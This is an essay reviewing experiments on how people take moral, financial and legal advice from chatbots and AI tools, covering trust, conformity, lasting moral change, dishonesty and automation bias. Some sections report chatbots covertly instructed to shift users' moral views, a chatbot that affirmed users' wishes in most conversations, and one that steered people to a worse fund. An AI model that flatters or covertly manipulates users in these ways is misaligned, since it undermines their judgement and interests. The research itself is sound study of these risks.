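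Many philosophers think it is a mistake to take someone's word about ethics, though it is sensible to take a physicist's word about physics. They find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so. A person who does this may hold the right view without understanding it, so they cannot apply it to a new case or explain themselves to the people they affect. They also get no practice at making moral judgements.

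The opposing view is that results matter more, and that anyone who can find a better moral judge, which might be a chatbot, should listen to it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. A panel of 187 people, including scholars and clergy, found them about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. But advice that seems useful isn't necessarily correct. ChatGPT's contradictory answers about the trolley problem would each have sounded reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

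Landes and colleagues examined whether people were taking the adviser's word. If they were, a more credible adviser should be more persuasive, and a recommendation should persuade people about as well without reasons as with them. The first two studies tested the effect of credibility.

In the first study, which included the promise to sell a laptop to an uncle, some participants believed that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a supposed doctor of philosophy. ChatGPT had written all of it. Participants trusted Shields more when the advice was altruistic, but trusted both advisers about equally little when it was selfish. Shields was not detectably more persuasive. His label changed the effect of the advice by an estimated two points, but with only 189 participants, the margin of error was about 11 points in either direction, nearly as large as the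 advice's whole effect of about 13 points. The study therefore cannot show that the two advisers were equally persuasive.

The second study tested credibility more directly by letting 490 people judge the adviser's quality for themselves. Participants first gave their opinion on a dilemma, then tried "AdviceAI", which the researchers said they were developing. It was actually ChatGPT, instructed to be either helpful or useless. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the helpful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33.

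Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma, supposedly from the same AdviceAI, and answered again. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point slider, and whether they had seen the useful or the useless version of the adviser made no significant difference. Landes and colleagues' statistical model implies that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had seen. Altruistic advice moved people the other way, by about six points if they had seen the useful version and 11 if they had seen the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance.

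This is better evidence than the first study's that credibility matters little, but people's opinion of the useless adviser had partly recovered by the time they answered. After reading its one sensible piece of advice, they rated its quality at about zero, up from −33. Some may have concluded that it was bad at office politics but adequate at ethics, or that the developers had fixed it. People still thought it much worse than the useful version, yet they were just as willing to change their answers.

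Selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22.2 points and altruistic advice by 14.8, counting changes in either direction. This difference may have arisen because most participants started on the altruistic side, and it does not necessarily show that they wanted permission to be selfish. In the third study, which used the same design, the average starting point in two of the three groups was about 25. Someone at 25 can move 75 points towards selfishness but only 25 towards altruism. Participants also had no money at stake when they moved the slider, so their answers may not predict how people treat selfish advice when real money is involved.

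The size of these changes also can't be generalised to everyday dilemmas. ChatGPT's advice had made a significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas in the first study, and Landes and colleagues deliberately chose two of those three, about the laptop and a used car, for the second. This was reasonable, since they could hardly compare how persuasive two advisers are on a question where neither persuades people. But the 18.5 points therefore come from dilemmas on which people were already known to be persuadable.

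### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study, with 663 people, kept the useful AdviceAI, gave everyone selfish advice, and varied the reasons for it. One group read the same reasons as before. Another read a bare recommendation, with a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the text about as long. The third read absurd reasons: laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200, and fortune-telling squirrels predict that the higher price will make the seller a legend.

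The bare recommendation moved people about seven points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved them about seven points towards altruism.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and accept it if they notice nothing wrong. This would explain why a bare recommendation worked and an absurd argument did not. It would also explain the second study, because people who judge each answer separately have little reason to consider the adviser's record.

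Participants who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink, but their answers changed no more than those of participants who read no reasons. Krügel and colleagues' participants likewise found advice with reasons more plausible but followed it no more often. People seem to judge the quality of an argument accurately but give it little weight in their decisions.

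Landes and colleagues' study provides weaker evidence for this than Krügel and colleagues' does. Its figures are compatible with good reasons adding nothing to the effect of the bare recommendation, but also with good reasons doubling it. The bare recommendation also has the same weakness as the bare advice about the trolley, because it mentioned both prices and readers could easily see why someone might sell the laptop online. The absurd version may have backfired because people were attending to reasons and took the squirrels as a sign that there was no better argument for the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire and advise caution about it.

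Researchers could test these explanations by telling some participants that a coin toss had chosen the recommendation. Participants who follow advice because they trust the adviser's judgement should then disregard the recommendation. If people still shifted their views towards it, it would have to be influencing them in some other way, perhaps by prompting them to reconsider or by giving them an excuse to stop thinking.

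### Utilitarian advisers

People's trust in an adviser also depends on what it advises. Utilitarian advice favours the action with the best overall consequences, such as sacrificing one stranger to save five people. Deontological advice follows moral rules, such as the rule against using a person merely as a means. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

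This makes it less likely that the gap between trust and influence is limited to British or American participants. The distrust of utilitarian advice also fits earlier experiments that Landes and colleagues cite, in which people expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrusted utilitarian advisers. People may reason that an adviser willing to sacrifice a stranger for the greater good would also sacrifice them.

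*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation with four studies, examined the effect of advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Deontological advice reliably produced more deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no meaningful difference.

In Krügel and colleagues' two experiments, by contrast, 63% to 78% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice to push, depending on the group. Most people normally oppose pushing, so the utilitarian advice must have moved many of them, but there was no group without advice, so the exact effect can't be calculated. The larger experiment also used only one dilemma. Wolff's nine dilemmas and the 12-country study are a better guide to the general pattern, and they suggest that it is harder to talk people into harming someone than out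 of it. Participants in the drone experiments showed the same reluctance when they kept the answer "civilians".

A chatbot's moral advice could affect more people if it consistently leans one way, because it then pushes every user in the same direction. In 2022, ChatGPT's answers to the trolley problem varied from one conversation to the next, so its influence on different users would have partly cancelled out. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas later became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, in which a chatbot picks up a moral leaning from its users and reinforces it by repeating it to them as advice.

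### When advisers disagree

Krügel and colleagues suggest that users should ask a chatbot for the arguments on the other side. Wolff's third study tested something close to this by giving people advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people mostly followed their advice. When the advisers disagreed, people showed no general preference for either one and decided based on what the advice said and how helpful they found it.

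This could mean that conflicting advice makes people think about its content. It would also count against the idea that they only want to escape the choice, since two opposite recommendations leave them with the same choice as before. But people who ignored both advisers would produce the same result, because each would pick the option they already preferred and seem to have chosen by content. They might then describe the adviser who agreed with them as more helpful, which is selective adherence, or following advice only when it fits one's existing preference.

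Wolff's fourth study avoids part of this problem because people decided before they received advice. They were much less likely to stand by their decision if the advice opposed it, particularly if they had made a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma or any choice in an everyday one. The AI and the human adviser were again about equally influential. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports that people's moral judgements changed substantially after a chatbot argued against their answers, though it had no human adviser for comparison. A chatbot can therefore influence people who have already decided.

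An adviser can also apply social pressure. In classic conformity experiments, people gave plainly wrong answers to easy questions because everyone else in the room had done so. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted the method to moral dilemmas with 165 participants. A control group answered without any influence. Other participants joined a video call in which six actors unanimously gave answers that most people would reject. The rest heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI, give such answers with or without a sentence or two of justification. Participants answered both aloud and on a private form.

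Participants conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as they did to the human majority, and significantly less to the AI that gave none. In interviews, one participant who had heard only the AI's verdicts without reasons called it "a soulless machine", and others thought it needed more training. Participants who had heard its reasons tended to describe it as rational and well informed about ethics.

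This seems to contradict the findings of Krügel and colleagues and of Landes and colleagues that reasons made little difference. The number of dilemmas may explain the difference. Krügel and colleagues' participants read one recommendation, whereas Venerina and colleagues' heard 12 that went against ordinary moral opinion. After a few of those, people might well suspect that the machine was faulty unless it gave reasons. Landes and colleagues' idea that people look for signs of trouble would then explain both results, because reasons would matter mainly when the recommendation already looked wrong.

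This experiment provides limited evidence because each group had only about 40 people and the paper is unclear about how conformity was scored. It describes the reference answers both as coming from the control group and as the answers a conforming participant would give, though these should be opposites. The comparison of spoken and private answers is easier to interpret. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed markedly from the same people's private written answers. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. People often agreed with a human majority only to avoid standing out, but they hardly ever pretended to agree with a machine. A change of answer after a chatbot's advice is therefore more likely to be sincere than one made to match a human majority.

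### The right answer for the wrong reasons

People can agree with an adviser's recommendation but reject its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how this affects which adviser people want. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three artificial advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the replies were as follows.

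| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Same answer, other values | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Other answer, same values | Stay at home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

The last column shows how often, across all eight dilemmas, people picked each adviser as the one they would want to ask. They preferred the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. If they had simply wanted an adviser who shared their values, the first should have been more popular than the second, but it was not detectably more popular. Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to an adviser for an alternative they hadn't considered, as long as it starts from something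 they care about.

However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred answer from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do. Many kind people would stay at home and prepare, and the third adviser agreed with them. The study also measured which adviser people chose, not whether any of the advice changed their minds. If the finding holds, an adviser could use the same approach to lead people away from their own values while seeming to share them.

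The preference faded when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close to them or screening job candidates. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The 12% and 38% figures come from the same six situations, but the drafting tasks were different. People with stronger value preferences were more likely to decline advice and drafts. The people with the firmest moral views may therefore be the least likely to consult a chatbot, and experiments that give everyone advice would then overstate its influence on them.

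### Whether the change lasts

If people use advice only to escape an unpleasant choice, its effect should fade once the choice is over. Landes and colleagues suspected that the changes they saw might be short-lived, because people who are persuaded without much thought about the arguments tend to return to their earlier views.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with longer conversations. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one instructed to reason deontologically and the other in a utilitarian way, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

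Lyu and colleagues used a method that separately estimates how much people care about consequences and how much they care about the rule against killing. A simple count of utilitarian answers would not have shown which had changed, since someone may approve of pushing the stranger either because they care more about the five or because they care less about the rule. The method includes some dilemmas where the harm would serve the greater good and others where it would not. A person who objects to harm in both kinds of case is following a rule, while a person who objects only when the harm would not serve the greater good is weighing consequences.

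Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large differences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues report from a second experiment that the shifts also affected opinions on contested social policies. This would not be explained by participants remembering their earlier answers to the dilemmas and repeating them to be consistent. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people only want to be rid of a difficult choice. It suggests that when a chatbot argues for the same principle across 20 conversations, people absorb some of the principle along with the recommendations. A single recommendation without an argument may work quite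 differently, and nobody has shown that its effect would last two weeks.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that even brief conversations may be enough to change people's moral judgments. Its 53 participants rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and four with one that was not. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Persuasion does not usually grow after a conversation ends, and with so few participants the result needs to be replicated. Participants did not notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them and rated the two as equally convincing, so their own reports would not have revealed which one had influenced them.

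## Advice to cheat or act selfishly for real money

Someone who follows a chatbot's selfish advice about an imaginary laptop gains nothing. Behavioural economists prefer to study choices that change how much participants take home, because people then have to give up money to act on their principles, not just state them. Real money also changes what it means to disagree with an adviser. A person tempted to cheat already has two answers in mind, the profitable one and the honest one, and the adviser recommends one of them. Advice to cheat may offend the person's conscience but suit their interests, so they may be glad to hear it.

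### A die that nobody else can see

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Participants earned £0.50 per point reported, up to £3 for a six, although the researchers paid only a random tenth of them. Because the rolls were private, the researchers could not tell which individuals lied. But honest reports should average 3.5, so a large group that averages well above this must include some liars.

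The researchers first had other people write advice. Some writers could earn a bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a six. They then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on the honest and dishonest texts separately to produce both kinds. The researchers removed incoherent or unclear texts and kept 20 of each kind from each source.

Participants in eight groups each read one of these texts before reporting their roll. Half the groups learned whether a person or an AI had written it, and the others learned only that the two were equally likely. A ninth group read no advice and reported an average of 3.99, so people lied a little even without encouragement.

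| Advice | AI, source disclosed | AI, source hidden | Person, source disclosed | Person, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.88 | 3.93 |
| Lie for more money | 4.62 | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

Dishonest advice raised the average report by about 0.6, or 15%, whoever had written it. Honest advice made no detectable difference.

Most people who read the dishonest advice still did not lie as much as it encouraged. Without advice, 20.7% of participants reported a six, compared with 32.4% of those who read the AI's dishonest advice without being told its source. One in six would have rolled a six by chance. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5% of those who rolled something else claimed a six without advice, and about 19% did so after reading the advice. The other 81% of people who read the advice and didn't roll a six may include some who told a smaller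 lie, such as reporting a four after rolling a two.

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but disclosure did not reduce lying in this experiment. People who knew that an AI had written the dishonest advice lied as much as people who did not know. When the researchers hid the source, participants guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

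The match between AI and human advice is not very surprising, because GPT-J was trained on the human texts and the researchers held both to the same standard. The experiment shows that labelling the advice as AI or human made little difference, but it doesn't show that any AI would corrupt people as much as any person would.

The evidence that honest advice fails to reduce lying is also weaker than it seems. The group without advice exceeded the honest average by only about 0.5, so honest advice could remove much less lying than dishonest advice could add. Even with all four honest-advice groups combined, the margin of error is wide enough that honest advice could have removed about half of the lying. The instructions had also already told everyone to report what they rolled, so honest advice gave them no new information.

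### Advice about giving

In other experiments, people divide money between themselves and someone else. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) reports that people cooperated more and gave more after human advice than after AI advice, which seems to conflict with Leib and colleagues' result. But the human and AI texts were not matched as they were in Leib and colleagues' study. In the published version, Babin and Chauhan (2026) describe the human advice as more specific and more concerned with social norms, and the AI advice as focused on risk and strategy. People may have given more because of the content of the advice rather than its source.

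*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single text with a live chat. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the split with the chatbot GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told neither kind of adviser which way to argue.

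Participants found the chatbot more trustworthy than human advisers and its advice more convincing. The chatbot also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly between participants who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40).

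This result is compatible with the chatbot having cut donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1 compared with no advice, so it does not rule out an effect on generosity. Over a third of the people who talked to a human doubted that their adviser was human, but excluding them did not change the main results.

The chatbot may have changed little because it went along with whatever each person already wanted. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Users will rarely have a disagreement to resolve with an adviser that adapts to them in this way.

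### Does advice soften the punishment?

Advice may change how other people treat someone afterwards, even if it doesn't change what that person does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) gave 60 people a choice between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Each point was worth four pence. Some people read advice from GPT-4 or a person to choose either the selfish or the generous option, and others read no advice.

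Sixty people across five groups are far too few to show whether the advice changed their choices, which the researchers collected mainly so that the punishments would be real. The main participants were 633 Americans, who could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the people who chose. Each point spent took three points from the person punished. The punishers knew what that person had chosen, which option the advice had favoured and whether an AI had written it, but they did not read the advice itself.

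| What the selfish person had been advised | Points spent on punishment | Loss to the selfish person |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.34 | 52p |
| Nothing | 5.41 | 65p |
| To be generous | 6.12 | 73p |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment for acting selfishly by about 13 pence. The reduction did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers, although people held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI when someone followed the selfish advice.

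Advice can also make selfishness harder to excuse. Evaluators punished people most harshly for acting selfishly after being advised to be generous. This was partly because evaluators disliked people ignoring advice in general, and they punished even generous people slightly more for going against selfish advice. But the added punishment for going against advice was over three times as large when the choice was selfish.

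A person who wants an excuse should therefore prefer an adviser who will reliably supply one. *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, an earlier experiment on advisers and blame, suggests that such an excuse works even when onlookers know the adviser's motive. Everyone knew that the advisers had an incentive to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear, yet selfish advice still substantially reduced punishment, partly because it seemed to make the selfish act look more necessary and partly because it changed how moral the act seemed. An agreeable chatbot might provide the same excuse, though nobody in Leib and colleagues' experiment could choose their adviser or ask again for an answer they liked better.

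### Obeying a pointless rule

Advice to lie or keep the money offers people something they may want. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) instead tested a rule that cost people money to follow. They showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins, which disappeared at a rate of one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep what was left. The rule told them to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

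Some participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others learned that a fellow participant in online studies had chosen it. This was true in the limited sense that both ChatGPT and people had sometimes chosen the rule when asked. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose the rule, and it said yes 45 times. Among people asked the same question, 28% said yes.

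64.3% of participants followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than about seven percentage points. Participants said they felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant, but this did not make them less willing to obey it.

Participants may have obeyed the rule because the researchers put it on the screen as part of the study, regardless of who had chosen it. The study also had no group without a rule, so nobody knows how many people would have waited anyway. Presumably few would have, since waiting cost money and achieved nothing.

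Participants were also more likely to say they would follow ChatGPT's rule when they considered cases where more people disapproved of breaking it. The share rose from 44% when at most a fifth of others disapproved to 74% when more than four fifths did. These answers could affect participants' pay, so they were not just statements of principle. People may therefore be more likely to follow an AI's instruction in a workplace where colleagues expect everyone to follow it.

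### Persuasion or excuse?

Dishonest advice might have persuaded participants that lying about a die roll was acceptable, or it might have given an excuse to participants who already wanted to lie. Krügel and colleagues suggested that advice offers an easy way out of a hypothetical dilemma, and here using it as an excuse would also earn participants money.

Chatbots can persuade people even when no excuse is involved. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two investment funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. People had nothing to gain from choosing the worse fund, so the chatbot must have misled them rather than given them an excuse. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*,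 persuasion also made people's moral judgements stricter, but the changes did not extend to punishment, so a new moral opinion may not affect what people do about wrongdoing.

In the die-rolling experiment, the best evidence that people use advice as an excuse is that it changed their behavior only when following it was profitable. But honest advice had less room to change behavior, which weakens this evidence. Participants' own reports are mixed. They rated lying as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100). But the online appendix by Leib and colleagues shows that participants did not hold an AI that had encouraged lying significantly more responsible than one that had encouraged honesty. Participants also reported slightly more guilt after dishonest advice than after no advice (11 against 8 out of 100), although a good excuse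 should have reduced their guilt.

The rise in average guilt is hard to interpret because more people had lied, so each liar might have felt less guilty. Participants gave all these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have decided to lie first and found the justification later, as Leib and colleagues acknowledge.

The two explanations also overlap. Participants who read dishonest advice thought lying was more common than those who read honest advice did (76 versus 67 out of 100). Believing that everyone lies can make lying seem normal, and it is also a familiar excuse for it.

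A better test would give the same advice to people who will never roll the die and ask them how acceptable it is to lie about the result. If the advice makes them more tolerant of lying too, it is persuasive, because they have no lie of their own to excuse. If it only affects people who stand to gain, they are probably using it as an excuse.

Another test would let people pay to have a recommendation they have already read officially addressed to them. The recommendation would tell them nothing new, so anyone who paid would probably be paying for an excuse. *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions* comes closest to this test, with suggestive evidence that selfish people act more selfishly when advisers are available. For now, wanting an excuse seems a plausible part of the explanation for the die-rolling result, but that experiment cannot show how large a part.

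People who receive advice also keep more responsibility than people who hand over the whole decision. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found that people hand over whole decisions more readily to an AI than to another person.

### Small sums and distant victims

Participants in these experiments had little to gain by lying. Because Leib and colleagues paid only one participant in ten, reporting a one as a six was worth an average of 25 pence, and dishonest advice raised the average participant's expected earnings by about three pence. Larger sums would make lying more attractive, but they would also make it harder to dismiss as part of a game. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, or whether advice would then matter more or less.

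The victims were also remote. Lying about the die cost the researchers money, and selfishness in the other experiments mostly deprived a charity. Participants never had to face anyone they had harmed, and nobody could catch them lying about the die. Leib and colleagues point to evidence that people who lie in this task are also more likely to dodge fares and miss work without a reason, so the task does measure something about dishonesty outside the laboratory. But that doesn't show that a paragraph of advice would make people dodge more fares. A salesperson whose software recommends deceiving a customer could earn a commission by doing it, but would have to face the customer and could lose their job.

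## Judging guilt and risk with a faulty algorithm

Following bad advice about a defendant may send that person to prison and earns the follower nothing, unlike the die-roll studies, where following dishonest advice earned a little money at a research team's expense. Prison officials in Catalonia, Spain, already receive advice from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether an inmate will reoffend. They can confirm or change each estimate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

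These figures suggest automation bias but do not establish it. The 3.2% is a share of all cases, including those where the official would have reached the same conclusion alone. The 18% could still be well above the reoffending rate of other inmates. An official who changes an estimate also needs a second person to validate the change, so agreeing is less work. Experiments can test for automation bias more directly because experimenters decide when the advice is wrong.

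### Judging before the advice appears

Agudo and colleagues gave 150 Spanish adults three criminal cases, involving homicide, trespass and threats. In each case, all seven witness statements pointed the same way, towards guilt or innocence, though two were ambiguous. An invented AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

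About half the participants saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Both groups could choose a low, medium or high probability of guilt. These are the results for the case where the AI was wrong:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
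| Own judgement was accurate | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer was accurate with the AI's rating on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Adopted the AI's wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Chose "medium" with the AI's rating on screen | 43.2% | 46.1% |

The first row compares people who had seen the wrong advice with people who had not, so it shows how much harm the advice did, but not whether judging first protects people from it. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. They were still nine points ahead of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the true advantage of judging first could have been as large as about 25 points, or there could have been none.

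Few people deferred outright. Most of those who answered wrongly while seeing the AI's rating chose "medium", a compromise between that rating and the witnesses' evidence. This may have been reasonable, because the AI had matched the evidence in both earlier cases and its disagreement was a reason to be less sure. A juror who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt would acquit at "medium", so the compromise could lead them to acquit a guilty defendant but should not lead them to convict an innocent one. A parole board, however, might well keep a medium-risk prisoner locked up.

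In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen its ratings judged both accurately, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. If success in one case was independent of success in the other, accuracy per case was about 80% with the advice and 59% without it. By this rough estimate, the two pieces of good advice together raised accuracy slightly more than the one piece of bad advice lowered it.

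In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the witness statements were ambiguous, and the AI was wrong in three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence, the average judgement was 18 among people who had not seen the wrong advice and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Wrong advice therefore shifted average judgements by about ten points even though the evidence was clear, but the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale. Correct advice made no detectable difference this time, perhaps because people hardly needed it.

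Judging first again gave no detectable protection once participants saw the advice. Among those who had judged first, 31.3% were accurate in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. These figures make accuracy look lower than it was, because someone with a two-in-three chance of being right in each case would get all three right only about 30% of the time. Agudo and colleagues say the wrong advice again lowered the accuracy of those who had judged first to the other group's level. However, participants gave their first judgement on the 100-point scale and their second by choosing among three options, so the experiment cannot show how far their accuracy fell.

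There are still good reasons to expect that judging first offers some protection. People who see a rating first may anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. Having to answer first may also make them examine the evidence instead of looking for a reason to agree. Once they answer, they may be reluctant to change their minds, as Berger and colleagues found. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one on pretrial risk and one on the carbohydrates in a meal, in which people did best when they judged first. Researchers have also tried this order with physicians.

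The design of the second step may explain why Agudo and colleagues found so little. People had to confirm or change the AI's rating rather than reconsider their own, which made the AI's rating the starting point again. Showing both ratings side by side would be a fairer test.

Judging first can also be useful when people later abandon their judgement, because it records what they thought before they saw the advice. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any discrepancy. The first judge then doesn't have to resist the AI's advice.

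### Learning a system's mistakes

A first judgement is a useful check only if it is independent of the system. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people can keep making a system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants learned a simple rule for diagnosing a fictitious disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. The AI's label above each image was wrong whenever the cells were split 40 to 60 in one particular direction, and right otherwise.

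In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, ten of which the AI got wrong. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, had a second phase in which some participants lost or gained the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

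| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes without it, though in the second experiment they made about half as many. Those who had first practised alone showed that they could do the task, but then copied the AI as often as people who had not practised alone. They saw each new sample and its label together, so they did not commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether judging each case first would help.

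The averages probably combine two kinds of participant. Error rates varied so much between people that some must have copied most of the AI's mistakes and others few or none. About 81% of participants in the third experiment detected mistakes in the AI's advice, so a failure to notice them does not fully explain the copying.

Vicente and Matute think it more likely that people had learned a new rule from the AI than that they just needed time to start paying attention again after it was switched off. Some samples in the unaided phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the original rule gave no answer. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

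If the learning explanation is right, the behaviour is less careless than it looks. When an adviser is right about every easy sample and always departs from the rule near the boundary, people may infer that it uses information the rule leaves out. If they reason this way, they should adopt a consistent bias more readily than the same number of random errors. Vicente and Matute did not include an AI that erred at random, so they could not test this.

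Human reviewers who work with a biased system for a long time could come to share its bias. They would then disagree with it less often, even if they always judged each case before seeing the system's answer, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Verdicts that match prior beliefs

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) studied cases where people had more reason to prefer one answer than in the experiments above. Across three experiments, 804 English speakers read about an AI that monitored decisions in banks and courts and flagged people whose decisions were statistically unusual. One scenario had a loan manager who was unusually likely to refuse mortgages to same-sex couples, and another had a judge who was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases. In the first two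 experiments, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the person should be investigated.

Most participants leaned left, and they were more willing to investigate when the suspected bias offended left-wing beliefs. In the first experiment, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for a participant with average politics for the sample, and about half that for someone one standard deviation further right. The pattern was the same in the third experiment, where participants were asked directly about their attitudes to LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, and whether the accused should be suspended during an investigation. People with a favourable view of AI in general tended to trust the verdicts more in two of the three experiments, but they were not detectably more willing to act on them in any of the three.

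Liu and Moore interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people accept information that suits their beliefs and resist information that does not. But someone can believe the AI has correctly identified a pattern and still see nothing wrong with it. A participant who thinks polluters usually deserve to lose might accept that the judge rules against them unusually often and regard that as good judging. The participant's disagreement with the AI would then be about values, and making the AI more accurate would not settle it. The experiments also had no human auditor for comparison, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

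Selective adherence, which researchers have also looked for among recruiters and lenders, would weaken human review because reviewers would scrutinise the recommendations they disliked and readily accept those that matched their prejudices. Green and Chen found signs of this in a 2019 laboratory study of risk scores. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

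### From the laboratory to the courtroom

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports Green and Chen's finding that people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. In another 2019 experiment cited in the review, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The percentage may be based on all cases, including many in which the algorithm had already agreed with them. Most participants in such experiments were not judges, and none decided anyone's freedom.

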